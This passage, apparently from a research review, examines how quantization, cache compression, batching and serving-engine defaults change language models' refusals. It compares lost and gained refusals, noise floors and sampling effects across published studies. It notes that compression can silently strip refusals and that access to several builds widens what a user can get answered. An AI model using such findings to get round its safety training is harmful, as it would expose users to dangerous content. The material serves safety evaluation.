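The result may not extend to sampled replies. The strict version of the method preserves the large model's probabilities during sampling, but some servers loosen the acceptance rule for speed. Kadadekar tested a looser rule only under greedy decoding, where it can have almost no effect, and did not test newer designs that propose a tree of possible continuations. The main comparisons could also miss changes in the refusal rate smaller than about 7 points.

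In the same experiments, switching the calculations from one 16-bit format (FP16) to another (BF16) changed the text much more. Only 36% to 53% of replies stayed identical, but no safety rate moved by more than 2.7 points.

### Restarts, kernels and engines

Before blaming quantization for a changed decision, an evaluator needs to know the *noise floor*, which is how many decisions change when nothing intended to matter has changed, such as after a restart with identical settings. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) measured it for two Cloudflare models with 9 and 27 billion weights. These models choose one option from a fixed list, for example which of 77 purposes a bank customer's message has, and do not write replies or refuse requests.

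Each model made the same 2,400 decisions under every set-up, so 24 changed decisions equal 1%:

| What changed | Decisions changed, 9B model | Decisions changed, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
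| Engine, Transformers to llama.cpp | 6 | 16 |
| Engine, Transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| 16-bit to Q8_0, same engine | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to FP8, same engine | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to Q4_K_M, same engine | 139 | 84 |
| 16-bit to NVFP4, same engine | 139 | 136 |

Every source of noise stayed below 1%, and the effect of 4-bit quantization was clearly larger than any of them. The effect of 8-bit quantization is harder to distinguish from noise. Moving the 9B model to Q8_0 changed 21 decisions, while restarting its NVFP4 build changed 20.

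The Transformers library uses one of three implementations of a certain layer, depending on which software packages it can load, and the version in this test did not report which one it used. Installing a package for some other purpose could therefore switch the kernel and change about half a percent of decisions without anyone noticing.

One restart is not enough to measure the floor. When Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27B model's NVFP4 build a third time, it differed from the second run on 4 decisions and from the first on 22. They could not identify the reason. Their vLLM servers also handled 16 requests at a time, so differences in batching contribute to the restart figures.

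Changes from different sources don't simply add together. In the 9B model, switching from 16-bit weights to FP8 within vLLM changed 51 decisions. Switching from 16-bit weights in Transformers to FP8 in vLLM changed only 47, as the effects of the new weights and the new engine cancelled out on some questions.

It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to refusals. Most of the changes were in close decisions, consistent with the decision-margin model, so the noise floor for refusals will probably depend on how many prompts are borderline. In the 9B model, questions where the leading option had a probability below 70% made up 16.3% of the full test set but at least 86% of the changes in every quantized build. A chat model also writes many tokens, and two runs can diverge at any of them. Both Cloudflare models share one design and ran on one type of GPU, so the floor could be higher or lower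 on other hardware.

### Rounding the activations

Batching matters more when a server rounds the activations as well as the weights. Abbas and colleagues tested 8-bit builds that used LLM.int8(), which rounds both. They sent the 520 AdvBench requests to three of their models in batches of eight, once in the original order and once shuffled.

In SmolLM2-1.7B, shuffling changed 1 refusal label at 16 bits and 35 at 8 bits. Of those 35 requests, the model refused 15 only in the original order and 20 only in the shuffled order, so churn was 6.7% but the refusal rate differed by only 1 point. In Gemma-3-1B, shuffling changed 7 labels at 16 bits and 50 at 8 bits. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused almost everything, so its labels had little room to change, but shuffling changed the text of 19% of its 8-bit replies. The labels came from a keyword list, so some of the changes may be rewordings, as in Kadadekar's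 first batching study.

Rounding can turn a negligible difference into a large one. Suppose activations are rounded to the nearest 0.1, so that 0.0499 becomes 0 and 0.0501 becomes 0.1. Adding the same numbers in a different order could easily produce that initial difference of 0.0002, and rounding then makes it 500 times as large.

Abbas and colleagues tested this explanation on multiple-choice questions. LLM.int8() keeps unusually large activations at 16 bits and selects them based on the whole batch, which could also cause batch dependence. When this selection was switched off, the batch dependence remained in five of six models. Keeping all activations at 16 bits reduced it to the level of the original in every model. NF4, which rounds the weights to 4 bits but not the activations, was also stable, so a 4-bit build can be more repeatable across batches than an 8-bit one.

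Because answers depend on the batch, it is hard to count how many 8-bit quantization changed. Rearranging the batch changed 0.57 to 1.19 times as many multiple-choice answers as moving from 16 to 8 bits did. Even padding a single question with blank tokens changed 2.2% to 5.6% of the 8-bit answers. Batch order had less effect on the overall refusal rate. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 9.2 percentage points more often at 8 bits than at 16 in the original order, and 10.0 points more often in the shuffled order.

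The same amplification might explain the noisy NVFP4 restarts, because Blagojevich and Sunderland's NVFP4 builds also rounded activations. They did not test this, however. The 27B model's FP8 build rounded activations too, but none of its decisions changed after a restart.

### Default settings in different engines

Larger differences between engines tend to come from their settings. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared Transformers with five other engines, using 16-bit weights, greedy decoding and one request at a time. They applied the chat template themselves so that the engines could not format the prompt differently.

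Two of the models were tested on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests with attacks designed to get past refusals. Llama-3.1-8B resisted the attacks consistently in every engine. For DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which reasons at length before it answers, the attack success rate differed by 8.9 percentage points between the most and least resistant engines. Attacks on this model already succeeded 51.8% of the time in vLLM, so it probably had many more borderline requests than Llama did. Small differences can also grow more over its long reasoning.

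Pape and colleagues traced the causes of differences on mathematics and science questions, but not the cause of the 8.9-point difference. The largest differences they traced came from two hidden defaults in Ollama. It added a start-of-text token to the prompt even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and it applied a penalty for repeating words. On the mathematics questions, removing the extra token raised accuracy by 7 to 8 points in two models, and removing the penalty raised the reasoning model's accuracy by 11.7 points. Numerical differences between the engines had smaller effects, up to 3.5 points, and did not consistently help or harm.

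*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) points out that Ollama downloads its own version of the weights in GGUF format, so comparing it with other engines may change both the engine and the weights file.

These defaults may have affected the large refusal losses that Kadadekar reported for AWQ and GPTQ, because the baselines ran in Ollama and the AWQ and GPTQ builds did not. If Ollama behaved as it did for Pape and colleagues, the baselines and those builds differed by an extra token and a repetition penalty, as well as in their rounding and possibly in their templates.

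Commercial hosts are harder to study because they can change the engine, the batching or the model version without telling users, so Pape and colleagues excluded them. Published papers often don't name the engine either. Of 2,257 conference papers that ran open models locally and released no code, only 36% did.

### Rounding the cache

Compressing the cache had the largest effects. Xu and colleagues tested eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, keeping the weights at 16 bits and rounding only the keys and values. They measured lost refusals as a share of the requests each model refused before its cache was compressed. They classified the replies with WildGuard, which matched the agreed labels of two human annotators on 94% of a sample of 200.

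The table gives the results for seven of the models on the 520 AdvBench requests. The last column shows perplexity, where lower is better:

| Model | Refusals lost, 8-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit | Perplexity, 16-bit to 4-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 6.52 to 44,985 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | 5.22 to 5.37 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | 5.54 to 6.60 |
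| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | 6.86 to 7.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | 6.43 to 7.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | 7.73 to 7.85 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | 3.71 to 4.09 |

Refusals collapsed at anywhere from 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B to 2 bits in Gemma-2-9B, though the two models are similar in size. The larger Qwen model kept far more of its refusals at 4 bits than the smaller one did, but it still lost nearly all of them at 2 bits.

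Mistral-7B is the model whose lost refusals a normal quality check would miss. At 4 bits it lost 15.2% of its refusals, but its perplexity rose to only 1.03 times the original value. The refusal rate would barely have shown this loss either. It fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, because the model gained almost as many refusals as it lost.

Qwen2.5-7B failed much more visibly. At 6 bits, its perplexity had already reached 1,803, and it passed only 16.8% of instruction-following tests, down from 69.5%. At 4 bits, WildGuard labelled 97.2% of its replies to XSTest's safe prompts as refusals, up from 4.8%, even though the model had stopped refusing most AdvBench requests. The model seems to have broken down generally, in a way any user would notice, rather than lost only its safety training.

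A more realistic test used vLLM's own FP8 cache. With a 16-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B refused 99 of 100 AdvBench requests. It lost 7 of those refusals with the E4M3 format and 30 (30.3%) with E5M2. In the main experiment, it had lost only 0.2% with ordinary 8-bit rounding. FP8 does more damage because its larger values are far apart. Between 4 and 8, E5M2 can represent only 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, while E4M3 can also represent the halves. Losing 30 refusals is far more than the batching noise that Kadadekar measured at 16 bits, but Xu and colleagues ran this test only on the most fragile of their eleven models.

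To test longer inputs, Xu and colleagues put up to 8,192 tokens of encyclopedia text before the requests. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B still lost more than 90% of its refusals, while Mistral-7B's losses ranged from 1.5% to 13.8% and did not rise steadily with length. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than the length of the conversation.

The loss of refusals was hard to detect from speed statistics. Xu and colleagues used speculative decoding with a compressed cache in the large model, again Qwen2.5-7B. The model refused nothing with either a 4-bit or a 3-bit cache, but it accepted 23.5% of draft tokens with the 4-bit cache and 43.4% with the 3-bit cache, compared with 38.8% with the original 16-bit cache. The 16-bit baseline is puzzling because the model refused 87.5% of the AdvBench requests, against 99.0% in the main experiment. Greedy speculative decoding should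 not cause such a gap, so the prompts or the set-up must have differed in some other way.

### Why some caches lose refusals

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to where each stores the information it needs to refuse. Each position in a key or value is a channel, and a few outlier channels have much larger values than the rest. If all channels share one scale, the outliers make the rounding coarser for the others, just as an outlier weight does in its block.

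Suppose one channel runs from −15 to 15, and another, which helps the model recognise requests it should refuse, runs only from −1.5 to 1.5. A 4-bit number has 16 levels, so a scale that covers both channels puts the levels 2 apart. If the second channel is 0.8 for a harmful request and −0.8 for a harmless one, both values round to 0 and the distinction disappears. With its own scale, the second channel has levels 0.2 apart and keeps both values.

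The benefit of separate scales follows from the ranges. With $b$ bits, a range $R$ gives steps of size $R/(2^b-1)$, and the average squared rounding error is one twelfth of the step size squared. Giving a channel with range $R_c$ its own scale, in place of one set by the widest range $R$, therefore reduces its squared error by the fraction

$$1 - \left(\frac{R_c}{R}\right)^2$$

In the example this is $1 - (3/30)^2$, or 99%. If the refusal information is in the outlier channel, $R_c = R$ and a separate scale does not help.

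Nobody can read off directly which channels a model uses to refuse, so Xu and colleagues measure the effect on behaviour. They round the cache of the model's most sensitive layer, first with a shared scale and then with separate ones, and compute what they call per-channel reduction:

$$\mathrm{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with separate scales}}{\text{refusals lost with a shared scale}}$$

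Gemma-2-9B scored 100%, which means that separate scales prevented every loss at that layer. DeepSeek-7B scored 87.5% and Qwen2.5-7B 54.5%.

Models also differ in how many layers affect refusals when their cache is rounded. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer's cache to 3 bits removed 68.8% of refusals on a smaller set of prompts. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of the 48 layers each removed more than 10% of refusals when rounded alone, so keeping one or two layers at higher precision would not be enough to preserve them.

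### Repairing the cache

The proposed repair needs no retraining. An operator rounds one layer at a time and runs at least 50 prompts to find the sensitive layers, then measures PCR at the worst one with about 20 prompts. Depending on the results, the operator keeps the sensitive layers at 16 bits, gives every group of 64 channels its own scale, or does both. According to Xu and colleagues, this takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model.

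The best choice varied sharply between models. These are the shares of AdvBench refusals lost:

| Model and cache | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | A scale for every 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, protecting two of 28 layers restored nearly all refusals and made the cache only 7% larger. For Gemma-2-9B, the group scales worked, but protecting the early layers hardly helped. The recommended repair reduced losses in all nine models in the main set and in OLMo-2-7B, which Xu and colleagues had held out. Improving on no repair is a fairly easy standard, though, since almost any extra precision should help.

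The evidence for the underlying explanation is good but incomplete. Rounding only the keys caused at least 76% of the damage in eight of nine models. This fits the explanation, because outliers made the rounding errors much larger in the keys than in the values. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, cut Gemma-2-9B's losses at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.9%.

KIVI also cut Qwen2.5-7B's losses at 4 bits, from 90.3% to 13.8%. That supports the idea that outliers make the rounding of other channels less accurate, but it fits poorly with Qwen's middling PCR score of 54.5%, which is supposed to mean that separate scales cannot reliably repair the model. The groups of 64 may have failed because an outlier still affects the rounding of the other 63 channels in its group. The PCR score also doesn't determine the repair by itself. Yi-1.5-9B scored 50.0%, almost the same as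 Qwen2.5-7B, but the recommended repair for it was group scales, which reduced its losses at 3 bits from 19.9% to 5.4%.

Some repairs also use up much of the memory that compression saved. Repairing Phi-3.5-mini's 3-bit cache required keeping 15 of the model's 32 layers at 16 bits, which made the cache 47% larger, and the model still lost 6.9% of its refusals.

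## Can the rate stay the same while different harmful requests are refused?

The rate can stay the same because new refusals can offset lost ones. Xu and colleagues tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with 46.7 billion weights, on the 520 AdvBench requests. It refused 378 of them (72.7%) whether it used a 16-bit or a 4-bit cache. But with the 4-bit cache, it answered 40 requests that it had refused with the 16-bit cache and refused 40 that it had answered, so its decision changed on 15.4% of the requests.

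It is harder to say when such changes matter, because a model's decisions also vary when nobody has quantized anything.

### Counting lost and gained refusals

To find the changes, an evaluator compares the two builds prompt by prompt and sorts the prompts into four groups. These are the counts for Mixtral on 320 HarmBench requests:

| | 4-bit cache: refuses | 4-bit cache: answers |
|---|---|---|
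| **16-bit cache: refuses** | 101 | 19 (lost refusals) |
| **16-bit cache: answers** | 22 (gained refusals) | 178 |

Xu and colleagues publish percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them. Mixtral refused 120 requests (37.5%) with the 16-bit cache and 123 (38.4%) with the 4-bit cache. With the 4-bit cache, it no longer refused 19 (15.8%) of the original 120. It still refused the other 101, so 22 of the 123 refusals must have been new.

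If a build loses $L$ refusals and gains $G$ on $n$ prompts, then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{G-L}{n}, \qquad \text{churn} = \frac{G+L}{n}$$

Here the shift is 3/320, or +0.9 percentage points, and the churn is 41/320, or 12.8%. A study that reports both numbers in effect reports the whole comparison, because readers can use them to recover $L = n(\text{churn} - \text{shift})/2$ and $G = n(\text{churn} + \text{shift})/2$.

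The same calculation for Mixtral's other cache sizes gives:

| Cache | Refusals (of 320) | Lost | Gained | Shift (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 120 | – | – | – | – |
| 8-bit | 116 | 12 | 8 | −1.3 | 6.3% |
| 4-bit | 123 | 19 | 22 | +0.9 | 12.8% |
| 3-bit | 115 | 40 | 35 | −1.6 | 23.4% |
| 2-bit | 21 | 115 | 16 | −30.9 | 40.9% |

As the model is quantized from 16 bits down to 3, its refusal rate stays within 2 percentage points of where it started. But at 3 bits, the model no longer refuses a third of the requests it refused at 16 bits. The rate changes by more than 2 points only at 2 bits.

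Xu and colleagues' main measure is the share of original refusals lost, which shows losses even when new refusals keep the overall rate the same. But it doesn't count those new refusals, so on its own it can make a build look much less safe when the build has gained as many refusals as it lost. Their results also include a "flip rate", which they define as a share of all prompts, but its values can't be that because they are identical to the share of original refusals lost. For DeepSeek-7B with a 2-bit cache, 86.7% of all prompts would mean 277 lost refusals, but the model originally refused only 166 prompts.

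A model can also stop refusing some harmful requests while its overall refusal rate rises, so an evaluator who checks only for a fall in the rate would miss the change. With a 3-bit cache, Llama-3.1-8B refused 245 of the HarmBench requests, up from 209, but it no longer refused 25 of the original 209. It had not become better at recognising harm, since it also refused 30.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 7.6%.

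If both builds refuse the same share $r$ of the prompts, their decisions can differ on a share of at most $2r$ or $2(1-r)$, whichever is smaller. That limit is 2% of prompts at a refusal rate of 99%, and 75% at a rate of 37.5%. A stable rate is therefore much stronger evidence that individual decisions stayed the same when a model refuses nearly every prompt, as many do on AdvBench, than on a harder set such as HarmBench.

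A build that swaps 40 refusals for 40 others of the same kind is arguably just as safe as before for someone who uses only that build. But someone who can use both versions of Mixtral can get an answer to any request that either version answers. The original answered 142 of the AdvBench requests (27.3%), and the version with the 4-bit cache answered 40 that the original refused, so together they answered 182 (35.0%). Access to both versions matters mainly for hosted models, where a provider may run several builds at once, because someone who has the weights can remove the safety training anyway.

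### Why losses and gains often balance

Researchers have counted changed answers in compressed language models since 2024, when Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared six quantization schemes on five chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights. They defined a "flip" as an answer that changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Accuracy on seven standard tests moved by 2% at most, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Abbas and colleagues cite 2019 work by Hooker and colleagues for the earlier finding that overall accuracy hides which decisions compression changes.

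It is surprising that the flips balanced, because the models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones and each multiple-choice question has only one correct option. Damage should therefore have turned far more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the decision margin. The models were less sure of their wrong answers, which flipped at least twice as often as the correct ones, and this made up for there being fewer of them. Adding random noise to the weights of Llama-3-8B had the same effect. On a set of mathematics problems, 8.2% of the answers flipped, while accuracy went from 49.4% to 49.0%.

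Mixtral's AdvBench result looks similar. The 4-bit cache reversed 10.6% of the model's refusals and 28% of its answers. There were more than twice as many refusals as answers, so equal numbers of requests changed in each direction. On a list of plainly harmful requests, the ones a model answers are probably close calls, which are the easiest to reverse.

Changes in opposite directions can nearly cancel out in other kinds of decision too. In Shewale and colleagues' tests of models that choose the better of two replies, simple 4-bit rounding changed 6.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions. It made 94 correct decisions wrong and 96 wrong decisions correct, so accuracy rose by only 0.07 percentage points.

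Dutta and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how much a compressed model differs from the original as well as how well it performs. They argue that a compressed model is meant to stand in for the original, and that a user who relied on a particular answer will notice if it changes. Builds with more flips also tended to write worse replies in a conversation test, although a few scored higher than the original. The same reasoning applies to refusals only if the changed decisions come from compression rather than ordinary variation.

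### Would the labels have changed anyway?

Kaya's 8-bit builds give the strongest reason not to read much into churn. They predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the original models, yet their labels changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts, with no significant shift in the refusal rate. If such a small disturbance changes that many labels, one changed label does not show that quantization made a model less safe. Kaya bases every conclusion on the shift in the rate and treats churn as background.

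The argument also holds at 4 bits, at least for one model. When the opening of the reply was forced, the label for Llama-3.2-3B changed on 104 of 562 prompts, or 18.5%. It went from harmful to not harmful on 52 of them and the other way on the remaining 52. Kaya also sampled replies from both versions at a temperature of 0.7. Two runs of the original then disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, almost as many as the 19.4% on which a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit build.

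This noise floor would probably be lower on ordinary requests, and it depends on the hardware, the serving software and the judge. Kaya's greedy reruns on one computer reproduced every reply. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) ran four chat models with 7 to 12 billion weights five times each under greedy decoding, sending the requests to vLLM in batches of 32. The label changed at least once on 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, and only 17.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's prompts got exactly the same text all five times.

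Some of those changes came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Larsen used to sort the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. For 154 prompts, all five of Qwen2.5-7B's replies were identical, but Haiku labeled them inconsistently on 9 of those prompts. An evaluator can remove this noise by setting the judge's temperature to zero or by reusing one label for identical texts.

A judge can create churn even if it always gives the same text the same label. Xu and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 94% of a sample. If a build reworded every reply without changing which requests it refused, and the judge's 6% of errors fell independently on the old and new texts, the label would change on about 11% of prompts ($2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94$). That is close to the 12.8% churn in Mixtral with a 4-bit cache. However, the errors are probably not independent, because a judge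 tends to make mistakes on the same difficult prompts each time.

Mixtral's 8-bit cache gives a rough estimate of the real floor for churn, since it barely disturbs the model and the same judge labelled the replies. Churn was 6.3% with that cache, twice as high at 4 bits and almost four times as high at 3 bits, so the rounding probably caused most of the changed decisions at 3 bits. Those changes split 40 to 35 between the two directions, which is too even to show that the model answers more harmful requests. However, a list of what the original refused is no longer a good guide to what the 3-bit version refuses.

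### One-sided changes

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. In Kaya's jailbreak test of the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, churn was 16.8%, with 54 changes towards less compliance and 13 towards more. Churn was slightly higher in the forced-opening test, at 18.5%, but the changes split evenly, with 52 in each direction. Only the jailbreak test is therefore evidence of an overall effect.

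Even when churn is small, the changes can go almost entirely in one direction. When the models wrote the openings of their own replies to the 562 ordinary harmful requests, the MXFP4 build of Llama-3.2-3B differed from the original on 30 prompts (5.3%). On 29 of those, only the original gave a harmful reply.

Abbas and colleagues report both churn and shift for eight very small models that they rounded to 4 bits, which makes it possible to work out the losses and gains on AdvBench. These are four of the eight:

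| 4-bit build | Lost refusals (of 520 prompts) | Gained refusals | Shift in refusal rate (points) | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 121 | 25 | −18.5 | 28.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 62 | 30 | −6.2 | 17.7% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 54 | 3 | −9.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11 | 16 | +1.0 | 5.2% |

Gemma-3-1B changed more of its decisions than SmolLM2-360M did, but SmolLM2-360M's refusal rate fell further because nearly all its changes were from refusing to not refusing. Refusals counted with the corrected keyword list fell in six of the eight models and rose slightly in the other two, Qwen2.5-0.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B.

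A balanced split is reassuring only if the changed decisions were close. Most are, but Blagojevich and Sunderland found exceptions in their two models that choose from a list of options. When they rounded the 27-billion-weight model to NVFP4, it changed 28 of the 19,233 decisions in which the original had given its choice a probability of at least 90%. Neither 8-bit build of that model changed any. Although 28 is a tiny share, even a few such changes could matter for a model that refuses nearly all of a test set, because it may lose only a handful of refusals in total. An evaluator who finds a lost refusal can rerun the original on that prompt several times. If the original refuses only six times in ten, the loss may be chance, but if it refuses all ten times, that suggests the new build caused the loss.

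### When each refusal is a matter of chance

When a product samples its replies, the model refuses each request with some probability, and the refusal rate is the average of those probabilities over the prompts. Two builds can have the same average but pose very different risks when a user keeps retrying a harmful request.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that a build refuses prompt $i$. If a user sends each of $n$ prompts $k$ times and the tries are independent, the expected share of prompts that the build answers at least once is

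$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k}$$

Here are three invented builds, each with an average refusal rate of 95%:

| Invented build | Answered at least once in 1 try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every prompt with probability 0.95 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| Refuses a tenth of the prompts half the time and the rest always | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Always answers a twentieth of the prompts and never the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

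A test with one reply per prompt cannot distinguish these builds. After ten tries per prompt, the first build has answered eight times as many prompts as the third. For a given average refusal rate, repeated tries pose the most risk when a build refuses every prompt with the same probability.

Larsen's data on real models cover 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, with 20 replies to each from every model, five at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. On average, about 6% of replies complied fully. If each model had complied with every prompt at its own average rate, about 65% of prompt-model pairs would have had at least one compliant reply in 20. Only 454 of the 3,504 pairs (13%) did. In those pairs, the models complied about half the time, and Larsen estimates that a user would typically need two tries. These models are thus much more like the second invented build than the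 first. Repeated tries are a real risk for a limited group of borderline prompts but achieve little on most of the others.

More decisions changed at higher temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of prompts whose label differed across five runs rose from 5.1% under greedy decoding to 23.6% at a temperature of 1. Across all 20 replies, the share was between 18% and 28%, depending on the model. These figures count a move from refusal to partial answer as a change. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average over the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the instability was between refusals and partial answers.

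Prasad and Pal found more extreme cases among the nine models they tested. At a temperature of 1, their measure of how often decisions flip reached 53.0% among the vulnerable models, while the average success rate of harmful requests changed only modestly. They regard sampling as a larger risk than quantization. Combining the two usually did no more damage than their separate effects added together, so a 4-bit build does not seem to be especially fragile at high temperatures.

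Figures like these are hard to compare between studies that sampled different numbers of replies per prompt, because more replies make a disagreement more likely. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, the chance of at least one disagreement is 9.5% with two replies, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. Larsen's 18% to 28% over 20 replies could therefore reflect more consistent models than Kaya's 15.1% and 18.9% over two, though the prompts and labels also differed.

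Sampling more replies per prompt also makes each label more reliable. For Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1, the label of a single reply matched the majority label of five replies on 90.3% of prompts, and the majority label of three matched it on 94.8%. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples come from the same five replies.

Sampling complicates a comparison of builds, but the extra churn can be separated out. Suppose the original refuses a prompt with probability $p$ and the changed build with probability $q$. The chance that one reply from each gets different labels is

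$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first two terms on the right are the randomness within each build, and the last is the real difference between them. Kaya drew three replies per prompt from each build with the forced openings, and estimated that the first term averages 0.091 for the original Llama-3.2-3B and the second averages 0.101 for its 4-bit build. These add up to 19.2% churn. The measured churn was 19.4%, which leaves about 0.2 points for the real difference, an amount indistinguishable from zero.

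This supports Kaya's view that the 4-bit Llama behaves like another sample of the original in that test. But the estimate is imprecise. Kaya's interval for the extra churn runs from −3.2 to +4.1 points, and an extra 3 points would equal about 17 of the 562 prompts changing from certain refusal to certain compliance. For Qwen2.5-3B, the randomness within the build rose from 0.075 to 0.103. The increase is distinguishable from zero, so the 4-bit build was less consistent from one run to the next.

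### Which kinds of request change?

So far every lost refusal has counted the same, whether the request was for song lyrics or a nerve agent. This invented example shows what that can hide:

| Invented prompts | Number | Original refuses | Changed build refuses | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making weapons | 100 | 98 | 88 | 10 | 0 |
| Copyrighted song lyrics | 400 | 302 | 312 | 0 | 10 |
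| Total | 500 | 400 | 400 | 10 | 10 |

The refusal rate is 80% for both builds. The churn is 4%, lower than in two of Kaya's three 8-bit builds, with equal numbers of changes in each direction. However, the changed build answers 12 weapons requests, while the original answered 2. Neither the total nor the churn would worry an evaluator, so finding this increase requires a separate count for each category.

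Few studies count the refusals a model loses and gains when it is quantized. Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) come closest in *HarmLevelBench*. They wrote questions on seven harmful topics at eight levels of severity, and tested an older model, Vicuna 13B, before and after quantization. They report the results by severity as average success rates for various attacks, shown as colours on a chart, so readers can't tell how many refusals the model lost or gained at each level.

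Xu and colleagues conclude that refusals to reveal private information are more fragile than refusals of direct harmful requests, but their own test is too small to show this. It has 19 direct requests, 21 about private information and 23 jailbreaks. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen2.5-72B lost one of its 19 refusals of direct requests (5.3%) and three of its 17 privacy refusals (17.6%). With a 3-bit cache, which should do more damage, it lost none of its privacy refusals and two of the others.

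Larsen's results indicate where borderline requests are common, although they concern sampling and not quantization. Larsen sorted the prompts into 12 categories by keyword, and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label:

| Category | Prompts | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 118 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 20% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0% |

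If quantization mostly reverses close decisions, many of the changes should be in the copyright category, where a mistake does relatively little damage. HarmBench includes copyright requests, so they may account for much of Mixtral's churn on that set. This is somewhat reassuring about severe requests, but 22% of the hacking prompts were also unstable, and the 15 self-harm prompts are too few to show that refusals in that category are stable. Sorting by keyword is also rough, and it left 292 prompts in no specific category.

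Safety losses can also be concentrated in particular languages. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), nearly every quantization method made models less safe on harmful requests in languages other than English, and Korean was among the worst affected. An English-only test would miss this even if it compared results prompt by prompt.

Research on social bias has broken results down further. Hua and colleagues measured how often 50 quantized models gave biased answers about particular groups of people. Averaged over all the models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1% and those about men rose by 1.6%. Among builds of Qwen2.5-14B alone, the average changes were −10.3% and +7%. In the most extreme single builds, the changes were −14.1% for short people and +18.6% for men.

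Those last two figures come from different models, so they don't show a 33-point gap within one build. They are also the most extreme of many results across groups and builds, some of which would be large by chance alone. The same problem would affect refusals. If an evaluator tests 12 independent categories and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 46%, so it is best to decide which categories are severe before seeing the results and to include enough prompts in each to detect a drop in refusals.

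## Does an equal refusal rate mean equal safety?

Two builds of a model can refuse the same harmful requests and still differ in ways that matter for safety. One might refuse more harmless requests, or give more dangerous detail when it does answer. Whether this makes the refusal rate a poor measure depends on how an evaluator uses it.

### The case for the refusal rate

To be useful for comparing two builds, the refusal rate only has to change when safety changes, even if it doesn't measure safety as a whole. There are good reasons to expect that it will change. Developers deliberately train models to refuse, so refusals are an obvious place to look for damage to that training. Both builds receive the same prompts, so a hard or easy list affects them equally. On a fixed set-up with greedy decoding, anyone can repeat the test and get much the same result.

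The test also takes little compute. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) used 361 GPU-hours to generate open-ended answers about social groups, but only 26 for short tests of refusal, over-refusal and multiple-choice bias, although the short tests covered fewer builds.

Some direct evidence suggests that harmful replies rise when refusals fall. In Abbas and colleagues' eight small models, refusals as measured by WildGuard fell by 4.2 points at 4 bits, while harmful replies rose by 3.9 points. Harmful replies rose significantly in four models, the same four in which the corrected keyword list found a significant fall in refusals, so an evaluator using only that list would have identified the right models. But refusal rates should track harm best on AdvBench, because nearly any real answer to its requests is harmful.

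An unchanged refusal rate is reassuring only if the rate usually changes when safety gets worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one compressed build in ten is less safe than its original, and that the refusal rate stays the same for 95% of the builds that are just as safe. If the rate changes for 80% of the less safe builds, finding no change lowers the probability that a build is less safe from 10% to 2.3%. If it changes for only 30% of them, the probability falls only to 7.6%, so an unchanged rate is weak evidence that the build is as safe as its original.

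### More refusals without better judgement

A model that refused everything would score 100% on any list of harmful requests. A higher refusal rate can therefore mean that a build detects harmful requests better, or just that it refuses more requests of every kind.

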